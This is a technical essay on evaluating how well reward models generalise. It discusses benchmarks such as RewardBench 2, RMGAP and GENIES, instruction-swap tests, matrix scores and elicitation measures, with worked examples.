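Many benchmarks for reward models reuse prompts from public tests, and those prompts may be in a reward model's training data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. They checked that the prompts didn't overlap with 20 widely used tests. Most of the responses came from 20 language models. In five of the six subject areas, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

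Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench. We can't attribute the whole drop to the new prompts, because the responses and some of the subject areas were also new, and the number of responses per prompt rose from two to four. Suppose a reward model ranks a good response above a bad one 90% of the time. To pick the good response out of four, it must rank that response above all three bad ones, which it would do about 73% of the time (0.9³) if the comparisons were independent. They aren't independent, because they share the good response, and this would usually make the drop smaller. Even so, the change of format could still explain much of it.

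One part of the benchmark is especially useful for testing whether scores depend on the instruction. It adds a precise constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", that only one of the four responses satisfies. A model that ignores the instruction should score close to the 25% expected from guessing, unless some surface cue reveals the correct response. The top model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3% on this part and 84.1% on average. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 40.3% on this part and 75.8% on average.

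The benchmark's ability to predict a reward model's usefulness depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model on seven public tests. The quality of the chosen responses correlated strongly with the benchmark score (0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). They also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In this case, the benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies.

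Policies did much worse when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, or was trained on prompts unlike the policy's training prompts. The second finding has the same confound, so it does not isolate the effect of new prompts. Those reward models were trained on a different preference dataset, so the responses and the source of the preference labels also differed.

Later work also found weak links between accuracy and policy performance. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out reasons before judging. On one dataset, their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also took the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested whether a reward model's loss of accuracy on altered inputs predicts how well a policy trained on it performs. It found no clear relation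 (correlation −0.26, p = 0.47), but those figures imply a sample of only about ten reward models, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers one reason for such mismatches. During policy training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, and a benchmark may contain neither those responses nor those prompts. The relevant cell of the two-by-two table therefore depends on how the reward model will be used. If the policy trains on prompts that the reward model has already seen, accuracy on new responses to familiar prompts matters most.

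### Prompts on which reward models disagree

A fixed benchmark may contain few cases that distinguish two good reward models. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for such cases in a large pool of unlabelled prompts and collect verdicts only on the cases they select. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Take prompts from six public benchmarks and have a language model rewrite them into more complex versions, to reduce overlap with training data. Sample 1,000 of these and collect five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models.
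2. Score all 5,000 responses with each of ten reward models, and rescale each model's scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1.
3. For every two reward models, A and B, find the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy, |[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|. If A gives two responses 0.9 and 0.3 while B gives them 0.4 and 0.7, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.3)| = 0.9.
4. Ask a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, which response is better. A reward model wins if it agrees with the judge and its opponent does not.
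5. Convert the wins into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Ten reward models form 45 pairings, so the judge evaluates 450 response pairs instead of the 10,000 in the pool. Rankings were stable across five runs with different random samples. The judge agreed with the majority vote of three researchers on 94.5% of the 200 pairs checked.

The ranking differs sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader there, came last and agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. The OpenAssistant model that LeVine and colleagues tested in 2023 came eighth of ten.

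These percentages measure how often each reward model agreed with the judge when it and another model preferred different responses. Only one model can agree with the judge in each disagreement, and the ten rates average almost exactly 50%. A model with a rate of 24.9% matched the judge in only about a quarter of its disagreements with these particular models, but it could still be right on the great majority of everyday pairs.

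Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust some reward models are. That is plausible, but the rescaling in the second step could also contribute to their result. A preference model's scores for each prompt include an arbitrary offset. This offset cancels out when the method subtracts two scores for the same prompt, but it still affects the lowest and highest scores across all prompts, which the method uses for rescaling. If a model has large offsets or a single extreme score, rescaling will shrink most of its score differences towards zero. The method will then mostly select cases where the other model has a strong preference.

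The competition also has the original confound, because it combines rewritten prompts with responses from many models. One could run it twice on the same prompts, once with responses from familiar models and once with responses from new ones. This would be awkward with ten reward models, since each has trained on responses from a different set of models.

### When the whole dataset changes

Weak-to-strong training uses a small model's judgements as training labels for a larger model. It stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models trained this way still work on other datasets.

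Le and colleagues used three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. On each one, a small teacher model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) learned from half of the training data with its original labels, then labelled the other half to train an 8-billion-parameter student. For comparison, they trained another 8-billion-parameter model on original labels. They tested all three models on unseen pairs from the same dataset and from the other two in its category. With two model families, this gave 24 transfers to a new dataset.

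The student's advantage over its teacher usually remained when the dataset changed. With the plain training method, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers, by more than a point in 19 of them. Some gains did not transfer. With a method that adds a term to encourage confident predictions, a student trained on the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF beat its teacher by 1.2 points on that dataset but was 0.4 points worse than its teacher on another, Anthropic Harmless. Differences this small are close to the variation between training runs.

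Accuracy itself often did not transfer between datasets. One student model trained on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% there but 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing. Weak labels were only part of the problem, because the comparison model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels still scored only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, while the same kind of model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 72.6%.

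Averaged over the 24 transfers, changing the dataset lowered accuracy by 5.22 points even with original labels, and using weak labels lowered it by another 1.15. A method that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model reduced the additional loss from weak labels to 0.23. The loss from changing the dataset differed greatly between categories, with a mean of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness in the full accuracy results. In all four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained on another dataset beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

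Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the causes of these losses. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. The labels also differ. Anthropic Helpful records people's choices between two responses, HelpSteer3 uses graded preferences from several people, and UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset, uses GPT-4's ratings.

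The source of the labels is a third factor, so a full design would need eight cells instead of four. A smaller first step would be to have the same judges relabel a sample from each dataset. If accuracy recovers with the new labels, the reward model may have handled the new prompts and responses well, and scored lower only because the datasets were labelled using different standards for what makes a response better.

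## Test whether the score depends on the instruction

A reward model can do well on held-out instructions even if it ignores them. To check for this with the swap test, we keep the outcome fixed, change the instruction, and see whether the score changes as it should.

Given a photograph of a red cube on a shelf, a correct reward model gives a high score for "put the red cube on the shelf" and a low score for "put the blue cube on the shelf" or "put the red cube on the tray". The score should also stay high for a paraphrase, such as "set the scarlet cube on the shelf", and for any other instruction that the photograph satisfies. If the test didn't check this, a network that lowered its score for any unfamiliar wording would pass.

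### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Suppose a test has one photograph of a success and one of a failure for each of 20 held-out instructions, and the object is still on the floor in every failure. The rule "any object on furniture scores high" ranks all 20 pairs correctly. It would also do so for all 100 instructions in the toy language, because none of them would make the photograph of the failure the better one. A swap test uses the same outcome twice, once under an instruction it fulfils and once under an instruction it doesn't. A score that depends only on the outcome would be the same both times, so it would fail the test.

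The two kinds of test can disagree widely. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small language reward models (0.6 billion parameters) on the same pairs of responses but with different targets. One version learned to predict each response's helpfulness rating, and another learned only to output 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. On held-out pairs, the first ranked 69% correctly and the second 65%. The researchers then scored each response under its own prompt and under four other prompts chosen at random. The first version gave the true prompt the highest score 96% of the time and the second 60%, where guessing would give 20%.

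### How training permits the shortcut

A reward model can learn to ignore instructions if each scene in its training data comes with only one task. Write g(s) for the task that goes with the scene in outcome s, and R* for the correct reward. The function

h(s) = R*(g(s), s)

never uses the instruction it receives, but it agrees with every training label, because the instruction was g(s) in every example. The training loss is the same for h as for R*, so nothing in the data favours the function that reads the words. In a new scene, a network that has learned something like h may fall back on general signs of success, such as an open drawer or an object that has moved.

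Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the language input from three robot policies trained on LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks. The last column shows results for LIBERO-Goal, the part of the benchmark where all tasks share one scene.

| Policy | Success with language | Success without language | Without language, LIBERO-Goal only |
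|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

Fang and colleagues say all three policies keep high performance without language, which is fair for the first two but not for π0. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks.

A missing instruction is an unusual input, so these policies might still follow instructions when given them. Fang and colleagues therefore also gave them new instructions for other tasks that were possible in the same scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0.4% of attempts and the scene's original training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Completing the old task instead of the new one is strong evidence that the instruction had little influence, whereas failure alone could reflect a lack of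 skill. On one set of tasks, removing the familiar object from the scene raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%.

A reward model trained on the same data could learn the same shortcut. Training it on negative examples that pair an outcome with the wrong instruction, as LOReL does, would prevent this.

### A matrix of instructions and outcomes

A test with n instructions can cover all the possible swaps in a matrix. Each column is an instruction, and each row is a successful outcome for one of those instructions, in the same order, so matching pairs lie on the diagonal. Each entry is the reward model's score for that outcome under that instruction. The final score is the average of the diagonal entries after dividing each column by its sum. A perfect reward model, with zeros off the diagonal, gets 1.

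| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Outcome 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Column sum | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Diagonal entry ÷ column sum | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The matrix score is (0.60 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3 ≈ 0.67. The third instruction contributes the most because the other two outcomes score very low under it, even though its matching outcome has the lowest raw score of the three matching outcomes.

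An instruction-blind model always gets exactly 1/n. Let f(s) be the score it gives to outcome s. Every column then contains the same numbers, f(s₁) to f(sₙ), and has the same sum, F. After the division, the diagonal entry in column j is f(sⱼ) / F, so the average is

(1/n) × [f(s₁) + … + f(sₙ)] / F = (1/n) × F / F = 1/n.

The proof assumes only that the scores are never negative and that their sum is above zero. It holds however well f distinguishes tidy rooms from messy ones, or good writing from bad. A high f(s₁) raises the result for the matching outcome in column 1, but it lowers the results for the matching outcomes in the other columns by the same total. With three instructions, a reward function that ignores the instruction scores 0.33, so a score of 0.67 is evidence that the instruction matters.

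Preference models' scores can be negative, and each instruction can add an arbitrary offset to them. Replacing each score R with e^R solves both problems, because e^R is always positive and an offset now multiplies the instruction's whole column by the same number, which cancels in the division. With two outcomes, the matching outcome's share is then exactly the Bradley-Terry probability that it is preferred to the other.

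The matrix score depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Adding 1 to every number in the example leaves the ranking of the outcomes under each instruction unchanged, but the matrix score falls from 0.67 to 0.42. It therefore helps to report the share of columns in which the diagonal entry is the largest, which is 100% before and after the change. Without ties, an instruction-blind model gets 1/n on this measure too, because it ranks the same outcome first in every column and that outcome is right in only one.

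Some outcomes fulfil more than one instruction. If the robot cleared the tray by moving the red cube to the shelf, the final photograph shows success at both "clear the tray" and "put the red cube on the shelf". A correct model would then give a high score off the diagonal and lose points for it. Someone therefore has to check the off-diagonal pairs and leave out any that are not failures.

### Near misses decide what the matrix can detect

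Suppose the four tasks are opening a drawer, placing a cup, closing a door and pressing a button. A category-only rule gives 1 to any outcome of the right kind and 0 to everything else. Each column contains a single 1, on the diagonal, so the rule gets a perfect score of 1.0. It gets 0.5 if the matrix has two drawer tasks and two cup tasks:

| | Open the top drawer | Open the middle drawer | Put the cup on the shelf | Put the cup on the tray |
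|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top drawer open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle drawer open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup on the shelf | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cup on the tray | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal entry ÷ column sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both cases use the same reward model and differ only in the choice of tasks. With four different kinds of task, the matrix rules out a model that ignores the instruction, but not one that uses only the task's category. It would not reveal the errors that the drawer experiment in *CriticHack* points to.

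The general result follows from applying the earlier proof within each group of tasks that the rule cannot tell apart. A group of m tasks contributes m × 1/m = 1 to the sum of the diagonal, so a rule that distinguishes k groups among n tasks gets k/n.

With this formula, we can predict each wrong rule's score before running the test. For example, eight toy instructions might combine two colours, two shapes and two places. A rule that ignores only the place separates them into four groups, so it scores 4/8 = 0.5. A rule that uses only the colour scores 0.25, and one that ignores the whole instruction scores 0.125. A score of 0.5 would not show which word the model ignores, because ignoring only the colour or only the shape also gives 0.5. The positions of the high off-diagonal scores would identify the word.

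### Similar prompts with different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built an early swap test for language reward models, called Contrast Instructions, in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each item has two similar prompts that need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. The prompts come from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The researchers selected pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, as measured by a language model that represents sentences as vectors. The upper limit was meant to exclude prompts with the same meaning.

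The researchers tested reward models on two measures, using prompts c₁ and c₂ and their respective answers y₁ and y₂. Response consistency keeps the prompt and swaps the answers, so a model passes if R(c₁, y₁) > R(c₁, y₂). Instruction consistency keeps the answer and swaps the prompts, so a model passes if R(c₁, y₁) > R(c₂, y₁). Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, scored 53.6% and 49.4% respectively, where chance is 50%. On 100 items, the majority verdict of three of the researchers was right 82.8% and 81.7% of the time. Changes to the training data and scoring method raised the models' scores only to 57.3% and 54.1%.

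The instruction consistency figure would be weak evidence by itself, because of the arbitrary offset. Suppose a preference model gives two answers these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to prompt 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Answer to prompt 2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The first answer scores higher under the wrong prompt, so the model fails the instruction consistency check for it. But the model prefers the right answer under each prompt, and the failure comes entirely from the higher scores that everything receives under prompt 2. A double difference avoids this problem:

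[R(c₁, y₁) − R(c₁, y₂)] − [R(c₂, y₁) − R(c₂, y₂)] = (2 − 1) − (5 − 6) = 2.

This measure removes any amount that a prompt adds to every answer's score, and anything that makes one answer better under both prompts. A model that ignores the instruction always gets zero, and a positive value means matching pairs score higher overall than mismatched ones.

Offsets cannot explain the poor response consistency (53.6%) in Contrast Instructions, because that measure compares two answers under the same prompt. These early reward models did have trouble matching answers to similar prompts.

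### Four responses, each right for its own prompt

*RMGAP* provides a more recent and larger test. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic request and a prompt tailored to each response, in effect forming a 4 × 4 matrix. One item asks what "armed robbery" means. A short, highly formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. For maths and coding problems, automatic checks require every response to be correct, so the reward model must choose by style.

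A model that ignored the instruction would put the same response first under all four prompts and be right once, so it would score 25% on this best-of-four choice. It would score 50% in direct comparisons between two responses. The best of the 24 reward models tested was Qwen3-235B, a large general model prompted to rank all four responses together. It chose the right response 49.27% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller trained reward model, scored 49.16% on the best-of-four choice and 69.97% in direct comparisons. Both best-of-four scores are about a third of the way from 25% to 100%.

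Coarse grades can lower a model's accuracy below the instruction-blind score. A 7-billion-parameter general model that graded each response separately chose correctly only 20.02% of the time, probably because it often gave equal grades, which count as errors.

The benchmark also covers the second half of the swap test, where the score should stay the same. Each prompt comes in three wordings, and a model is consistent on an item if it ranks all four responses in the same order under all three. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was consistent on 57.95% of items and Qwen3-235B on 16.34%, although their accuracy was almost identical. The measure is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure even if the top choice never changes.

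Consistency is evidence of understanding only if accuracy is also high. A model that ignores the instruction would be 100% consistent, because the wording would not affect its scores. The two implicit reward models in *RMGAP* were consistent in 56% to 59% of cases, but chose the right response 30% to 31% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from such a model.

The language models that wrote the tailored prompts had access to the responses, which may make this test easier. A prompt may share words with the response it is meant to favour, so a reward model could gain some accuracy by matching words, even if its scores don't reflect what the user wants.

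### When the instruction conflicts with the default

Most reward models have a default preference, which shows when the user states no wish. An instruction that agrees with the default is a poor test, because a model that ignored it would still choose correctly. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) separates instructions that agree with the default from those that don't. Its benchmark has 3,725 pairs of responses, including text, images, video and audio. Each pair has a human-written criterion, for example that the first stanza of a poem about two cats should describe them vividly.

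They first asked each model to choose from each pair without seeing the criterion. Pairs where this choice matched the right answer under the criterion went into an "invariant" group, and the rest went into a "shifted" group. Then they tested the model on both groups with the criterion included. Accuracy was lower on the shifted group than on the invariant group, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two general models from 2024 used as zero-shot reward models.

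A model that ignored the criterion would repeat its first choice every time, so it would get 100% on the invariant group and 0% on the shifted one. The actual drops are much smaller, so both models used the criteria. But part of each drop would probably occur even if defaults had no influence. For instance, a model that misreads an image may choose wrongly both with and without the criterion, and such pairs all end up in the shifted group. To separate the two effects, one could give the same pair two opposite criteria and check whether the choice reverses.

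Training data can teach a reward model to use a stated criterion. Jin and colleagues trained one on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written preference. They had GPT-4o write each of these preferences to favour one of two existing responses, so the winning response depends on the stated preference as well as on general quality.

When trained on both kinds of data, the reward model chose correctly in 85.8% of the text comparisons that had a clear winner, compared with 62.3% when trained on the ordinary pairs alone. The underlying model scored 74.0% as a prompted judge before any reward training, so training on general preferences may have weakened its use of the criteria. However, its score is not fully comparable with the others, because it wrote out a verdict while the trained models output a score. For images generated from text, the written preferences made almost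 no difference (67.1% with them and 68.0% without).

### Random swaps and close swaps

The results of the prompt swaps in *Poolwise* seem much more favourable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,038 responses to 519 prompts. Responses scored higher with their true prompt than with any of four random substitutes in 88% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When the substitutes were the four most similar prompts in the dataset, the range was 88% to 98%. Paraphrasing the prompt changed scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, while random prompts lowered them by 1.1 to 3.7.

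This test compares scores across prompts, so offsets could have produced the result. To check, the researchers replaced every response with the same polite sentence, which fits all prompts equally well. The true prompt then came first only 19% to 21% of the time, as expected from guessing. The control was less reassuring when the substitutes were three related tasks that a language model had written for each prompt. For two of the seven reward models in this check, the true prompt beat all three substitutes in 43% and 47% of cases even with the polite sentence, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Part of these two models' success on related tasks therefore does not depend on the response.

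Input formatting can also distort a swap test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the marker that ends the response, the average drop in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's score under random prompts shrank from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations. If a reward model's score seems not to depend on the prompt, the input may just be in the wrong format.

The same Skywork model got fewer than half of the *RMGAP* choices right. The table compares its results from the two papers. The row on precise constraints comes from RewardBench 2. The guessing rates for the narrower and broader questions assume one substitute per prompt, which the paper does not state explicitly.

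| What the model has to tell apart | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The true prompt from four random ones | 99% | 20% |
| The true prompt from the four with the most similar wording | 97% | 20% |
| The true prompt from three related tasks | 97% | 25% |
| The true prompt from a broader question | 95% | 50% |
| The true prompt from a narrower question | 77% | 50% |
| Four responses, one of which meets a precise constraint | 49% | 25% |
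| Four responses in different styles (*RMGAP*) | 49% | 25% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tests use different data and some vary the prompt while others vary the response, but the overall pattern is clear. A random prompt is usually about another subject, so a reward model can reject it by checking whether the response is on topic. Even the most similar of about 500 varied prompts may ask for something quite different. The tests in the last two rows require the model to use the details of the request.

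A full answer to a question often answers a narrower version of it too, so the score need not fall when the question is narrowed. The result for narrower questions is therefore less bad than it looks. When the question was broadened, the original answer covered only part of it, and the model reliably gave that answer a lower score.

The toy language shows how large the gap between random and close swaps can be. Imagine a reward model that reads the colour and shape perfectly but ignores the place. It scores a photograph of the red cube on the shelf under the true instruction and under four others chosen at random from the remaining 99. Only three of the 99 receive the same score as the true one, because they differ from it only in the place. The chance that none of these three is among the four substitutes is

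(96 × 95 × 94 × 93) / (99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 88%.

With ties broken at random, the true instruction ranks first 94% of the time, well within the range that the six released models achieved with random prompts. Against the three instructions that differ only in the place, it ranks first 25% of the time, no better than chance.

Close swaps are usually the better test for a reward model that will be used to train a policy. During training, the reward model compares responses to the same prompt, and almost all of them are on topic. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe that takes less than 20 minutes, the policy will usually answer with a recipe, so the reward model has to distinguish recipes that meet both conditions from those that contain chicken or take an hour.

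## Set a floor and a ceiling for the score

A swap test can show that a reward model's score depends on the instruction, but not whether that dependence comes from reward training or pretraining. In the *Omni-Reward* experiments, for example, one model scored higher on text comparisons as a prompted judge than after reward training on ordinary preference pairs.

A raw accuracy on new instructions therefore needs two reference points. The floor is the accuracy of the base model (the pretrained model that reward training starts from) on the new instructions with no reward training. The ceiling is the same base model's accuracy after reward training on those instructions. If a reward model scores 80%, a floor of 79% would mean reward training added almost nothing, and a floor of 50% would mean it added a lot. A ceiling of 82% would mean little was left to gain. AGILE's raw accuracy is easier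 to interpret because its network had no pretraining, so its floor was the accuracy of random guessing.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) turned these reference points into two measures. They applied the measures to reward models based on LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of language models, with up to about 30 billion parameters. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date, but the method works for any base model.

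### Elicitation and differential elicitation

The reward model trains on one dataset, the source, and the test uses another, the target, which contains the new instructions and their responses. The measures combine three accuracies on the target:

- S is the accuracy after reward training on the source only.
- Z, the floor, is the accuracy with no reward training.
- T, the ceiling, is the accuracy after reward training on the target.

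Elicitation = S / T

Differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Elicitation is meant to count only the examples that the base model is capable of judging. A model that saw little Spanish in pretraining may do badly on Spanish instructions even if its reward training generalises well, and dividing by T corrects for this. Differential elicitation also subtracts what the base model could do before reward training.

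In one experiment, Clymer and colleagues trained their largest model on Python programming problems and tested it on US history questions. Its accuracy was 84%, and they report an elicitation of 87%, which implies a ceiling of about 97%. The floor of 78% in this calculation is invented:

Elicitation = 0.84 / 0.97 ≈ 0.87

Differential elicitation = (0.84 − 0.78) / 0.97 ≈ 0.06

With this floor, the base model would have had an elicitation of 0.80 before any reward training, so most of the apparent transfer from Python to history would already have been there. The floor is invented, but the result is realistic, since the same training method had an average differential elicitation of 0.07 across all tests of this general kind.

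Elicitation has a weakness in tests with two responses to choose from, because its formula assumes that a model can judge every example it gets right, and guessing gets half of them right. With a ceiling of 0.97, guessing has an elicitation of 0.52. It can also have a positive differential elicitation if the floor is below 50%. A report on a reward model should therefore give the result for guessing alongside Z and T.

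One could instead divide the gain by the gap between floor and ceiling, (S − Z) / (T − Z). In the example this is 0.06 / 0.19, or about 32% of the possible improvement. This ratio is easy to understand but unstable when the gap is small. Le and colleagues report this kind of ratio in their weak-to-strong experiments, with the small teacher model as the floor. In one case the student beat its teacher by only 0.45 points, but this was 173% of the gap, which was about 0.26 points. Differential elicitation avoids this problem because it divides by T, which is seldom small.

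It can still be a small difference between two large numbers, so chance matters. The two models judge the same examples, and only those on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Suppose there are 500 examples, and that reward training corrects 55 of the base model's mistakes but introduces 25 new ones. Accuracy rises by 30 / 500 = 0.06, with a standard error of

√(55 + 25 − 30² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.018.

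Treating the two accuracies as independent would give 0.025, which is too pessimistic here. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from testing on only one kind of new instruction.

### Tests built to expose a wrong rule

Clymer and colleagues assembled 69 pairs of source and target datasets, which they call distribution shifts. In each example, the reward model must choose the better of two responses to an instruction. ChatGPT wrote at least some of the text in most of the datasets. An undergraduate checked samples from seven datasets and agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. Agreement was only 61% in one of the seven, where the task was to predict which comment in an online debate had received more votes.

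In an extreme shift, the target may require a different skill (history instead of programming), harder problems, another language, or an unfamiliar format such as a modified version of Python. This is a demanding test, but a model that has learned the wrong rule can still pass if that rule works on both datasets. For example, if false or careless answers tend to read oddly in both Python and history, a model can pass by recognising odd text.

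Other shifts test whether a model has learned a particular wrong rule. In one pair, the better response is always shorter in the source and always longer in the target. A model that learned "shorter is better" would score 100% on held-out source examples and 0% on the target. Another target uses the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose intuitive answers are wrong, to check whether models prefer the mistakes people make. Other targets offer a reward for disobeying the instruction or request an incorrect answer.

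The same approach works in the toy language. Suppose the training photographs of failures always show the objects on the floor, so the rule "higher is better" agrees with every label. We can test the instruction "put the red cube on the mat" with a photograph of the cube on the mat and another of it on the shelf. On such pairs, the suspected rule scores 0%, guessing scores 50%, and a correct reward model scores 100%. These conflicting pairs need their own score, because the rule would score 50% on an equal mix of conflicting and ordinary pairs, the same as guessing.

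A score near zero is strong evidence that the model uses the suspected rule or one that closely matches it. A high score excludes only the rules that would fail the test, so each suspected rule needs its own test.

### What the LLaMA reward models learned

Most of the results in *GENIES* come from the largest LLaMA model, trained with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The model generalised well across the extreme shifts, where its average elicitation was 85%. When it was trained on ordinary Python problems, for example, its elicitation was 96% on problems in a modified version of Python. On the shifts that probe for a wrong rule, its average elicitation was 53%, about what guessing would give.

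Clymer and colleagues also took models trained on the extreme sources, such as Python and maths, and tested them on some of the probing targets. The table shows six of these results. The last two columns are calculated from the three accuracies.

| Source | Target | S | Z | T | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 0.63 | 0.19 |
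| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Maths | Personality traits | 65.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| Maths | Rewards offered for disobedience | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Pattern puzzles | Sycophancy (pandering to the user) | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 0.98 | 0.44 |

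Raw accuracy can mislead in both directions. Reward training lowered accuracy on personality traits from 87.2% to 65.0%, which looks like partial success on its own. Training on Python more than doubled accuracy on requests for a wrong answer, but the resulting 42.4% looks like complete failure.

The base model could learn to answer the trick questions perfectly, so the ceilings show that the worst results do not come from a lack of ability. After training on pattern puzzles, it got 13.2% right, far less than it would by guessing, so it must have been applying a rule that favours the wrong answers.

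Some models also favoured accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. For a model trained on general instructions and exam questions, the published differential elicitation of −0.09 implies that it preferred the requested answer only about 10% of the time. This is effectively a swap test, because the instruction reverses which answer is better. A model that always preferred the true answer would score close to zero.

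Another widely noted result comes from target instructions that include a bribe to disobey, such as one to name an animal without using capital letters even though capitals would earn $100. On these, the model trained on general instructions and exam questions had a differential elicitation of 0.02, which together with the floor of 48.3% implies an accuracy of about 50%. Clymer and colleagues write that the model preferred blatantly disobedient responses, but that accuracy suggests indifference more than preference. It is still a serious failure, because training on the target raised accuracy to 91.9%.

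The excellent result on sycophancy is weaker evidence than it appears. Many of the preferred responses in the sycophancy data contain the same words, so a model that happens to score those words high or low will get most of the examples right or most of them wrong. The hundreds of examples may therefore provide little more evidence than a single one. The model trained on general instructions and exam questions scored only about 42% on the same target.

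### Do reward models prefer predictable responses?

For their floor, Clymer and colleagues used a rule that picks whichever response the base model predicts better. The model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and the rule picks the response with the higher average log probability per token. This is the response with the lower perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

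Averaging the log probabilities of the tokens, rather than summing them, can change which response the rule chooses. Suppose response A has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and response B has three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The average logarithm is −1.15 for A and −0.92 for B, so the rule chooses B. The sum is −2.30 for A and −2.75 for B, so a rule based on the probability of the whole response would choose A. Each extra token lowers the sum, so that rule would often favour the shorter response for that reason alone.

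Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's average accuracy was 66%, but it made the same choice as the predictability rule on 70% of the examples. It therefore chose the more predictable response more often than the one that followed the instruction. The reward model also tended to be more accurate on shifts where the rule was more accurate (a correlation of 0.7).

Agreement of 70% does not prove that the reward model and the rule share a method, because any two judges who are each right 84% of the time must agree on at least 68% of the examples. But within individual datasets, the reward model was usually more likely to make a mistake on examples that the rule got wrong.

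The overlap is surprising because the reward model has no built-in preference for predictable text. Its final layer, which outputs the score, starts with random weights. Swapping the good and bad labels in the training data would reverse the preferences it learns. Clymer and colleagues considered three explanations.

The results give little support to the first possibility, that both methods fail on examples the base model can't judge. The ceiling was close to 100% for most shifts, and it had almost no correlation with the reward model's accuracy (below 0.07).

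The second is that the reward model learns the predictability rule from its training data. This is plausible because the rule chose correctly on 78% of the source examples for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones. If the reward model does learn the rule, its mistakes should overlap more with the rule's when the rule is more accurate on the source. Clymer and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of examples that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. If the rule makes 30 mistakes, the reward model makes 40 and they share 20, the overlap is 20 / 50 = 0.4. The rule's accuracy on the source predicted this overlap only weakly, with a correlation of 0.2.

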